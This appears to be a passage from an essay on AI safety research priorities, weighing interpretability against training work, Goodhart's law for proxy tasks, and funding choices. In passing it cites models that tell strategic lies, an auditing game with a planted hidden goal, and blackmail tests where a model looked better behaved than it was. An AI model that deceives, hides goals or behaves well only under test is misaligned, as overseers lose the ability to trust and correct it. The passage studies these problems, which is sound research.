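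Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries safety researchers. Ngo replied that the field's early researchers had tried to understand cognition, and that deep learning advanced when people put that aside to improve measurable scores. He admitted that it is easy to make the past fit such a theory. If he is right, the success of deep learning shows that trying to improve a score works well for getting what the score measures, but safety researchers have no score that measures what they want.

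Nanda's team grants that curiosity-driven research may produce the most important insights and that some of the field should ideally pursue it, though its members disagree about how much. Their advice to the next researcher, given in December 2025, depended on most of the field already doing basic science. Since then, Anthropic's team has changed its priorities as well. The case for leaving a crowded area weakens as people leave. In the table of made-up units, a fourth interpretability researcher adds only 1, but if someone leaves first, the new arrival adds 3. Whether the 2025 advice still holds therefore depends on how many people are still doing the long-term work.

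### When the task is a poor proxy

Researchers who choose measurable tasks face Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to maximise it. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind strategy, supports the change but treats this as a risk to the whole strategy. It warns that the harder researchers optimise a proxy task, the further the task is likely to drift from the real goal.

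The danger is easier to see with a little statistics. Write a method's score on the proxy task as its true value for the real goal plus an error. If the two vary independently, each following a bell curve, then the part of a method's lead over the average that we should expect to be real is

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error).

When the variances are equal, a method that leads by 10 points is probably about 5 points better at what matters. When the error's variance is nine times as large, the method is probably only about 1 point better. Choosing the higher-scoring method is still better than choosing at random. The lie detector is a worse case because its error isn't random. Researchers who keep adjusting it to raise its score are rewarded for exploiting the quirk, and may make it worse at catching real lies.

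The best-known auditing game shows how easily a proxy task can have a misleading quirk. A small fraction of the training data was obviously suspicious documents about the planted goal, so Nanda's team thinks some of the winning techniques amounted to an elaborate search for those documents. That might not work on a real model whose hidden goal nobody had written down. The team still thinks highly of the experiment. Its remedy is to keep looking for flaws in its own results, test them on different data, and replace any proxy task that no longer tracks the research goal. This helps with the faults that researchers can imagine, but nobody can check a proxy directly against AI systems that don't exist yet.

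*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that measurable tasks will crowd out understanding. But basic science can rely on poor proxies too. Researchers judged SAEs by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations, though nobody had worked out what real goal that accuracy stood for. Direct training work has the same weakness. Anthropic found that training on scenarios close to its blackmail tests made the model look better behaved than it was. Researchers in all these programmes need some tests that they don't optimise for, and a way to notice when a good score no longer means much.

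### A laboratory, a university and a funder

The best use of the next researcher also depends on who is hiring. A leading laboratory has its newest models, their training data and a lot of computing power. If one of its models attacks a real software project, only the laboratory, or someone it gives access, can examine the activations, so it has good reason to employ people who can do this quickly. It can also run the most convincing training experiments, and has commercial reasons to pay for many of them anyway, since customers want models that follow instructions and don't cheat. Its safety budget will add most by funding work whose benefits customers wouldn't notice, such as checking whether good behaviour in tests is genuine.

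Universities usually can't see inside the leading commercial models, but they can study open ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released their code, their lenses and a demonstration on an open Qwen model, so a student can build on the research without Anthropic's computers. Nanda's team thinks its preference for simple methods is even more helpful outside the large companies, because these methods tend to need less computing power and software. Training research is often more expensive. In the experiments on texts about well-behaved AI, each training run cost about $40,000, which a research group might afford only occasionally.

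This gives universities a comparative advantage in interpretability, but it isn't a reason to prefer either the ambitious or the pragmatic kind. An academic with a secure job can spend five years on a question that a company would drop after two weeks. However, the models academics can study in detail may differ from the ones that matter. Academics are also well placed to check companies' findings, since open models are suitable for this work and it earns little recognition inside a company.

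A funder choosing among these should ask what would happen without its money. Companies will probably pay for training that improves their products and for interpretability that helps with current incidents. They have less reason to pay for long-term basic science, for replications that might embarrass them, or for safety training that makes a model less useful. A grant may therefore add most in long-term basic research and in independent tests that show which methods work. If a funder thinks very capable AI is only a year or two away, it should fund the tests first.

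Some of the missing evidence would be fairly cheap to get. A contest could compare equally skilled teams with and without interpretability tools. Ten training runs at $40,000 each would cost $400,000 in computing, about a seventh of the cost of training the larger Olmo 3 model once. Salaries would add to this, and results from models of that size might not settle the question for the largest ones. But funders now have to guess how much another interpretability researcher would add, and the contest could at least replace part of that guess with a measurement.
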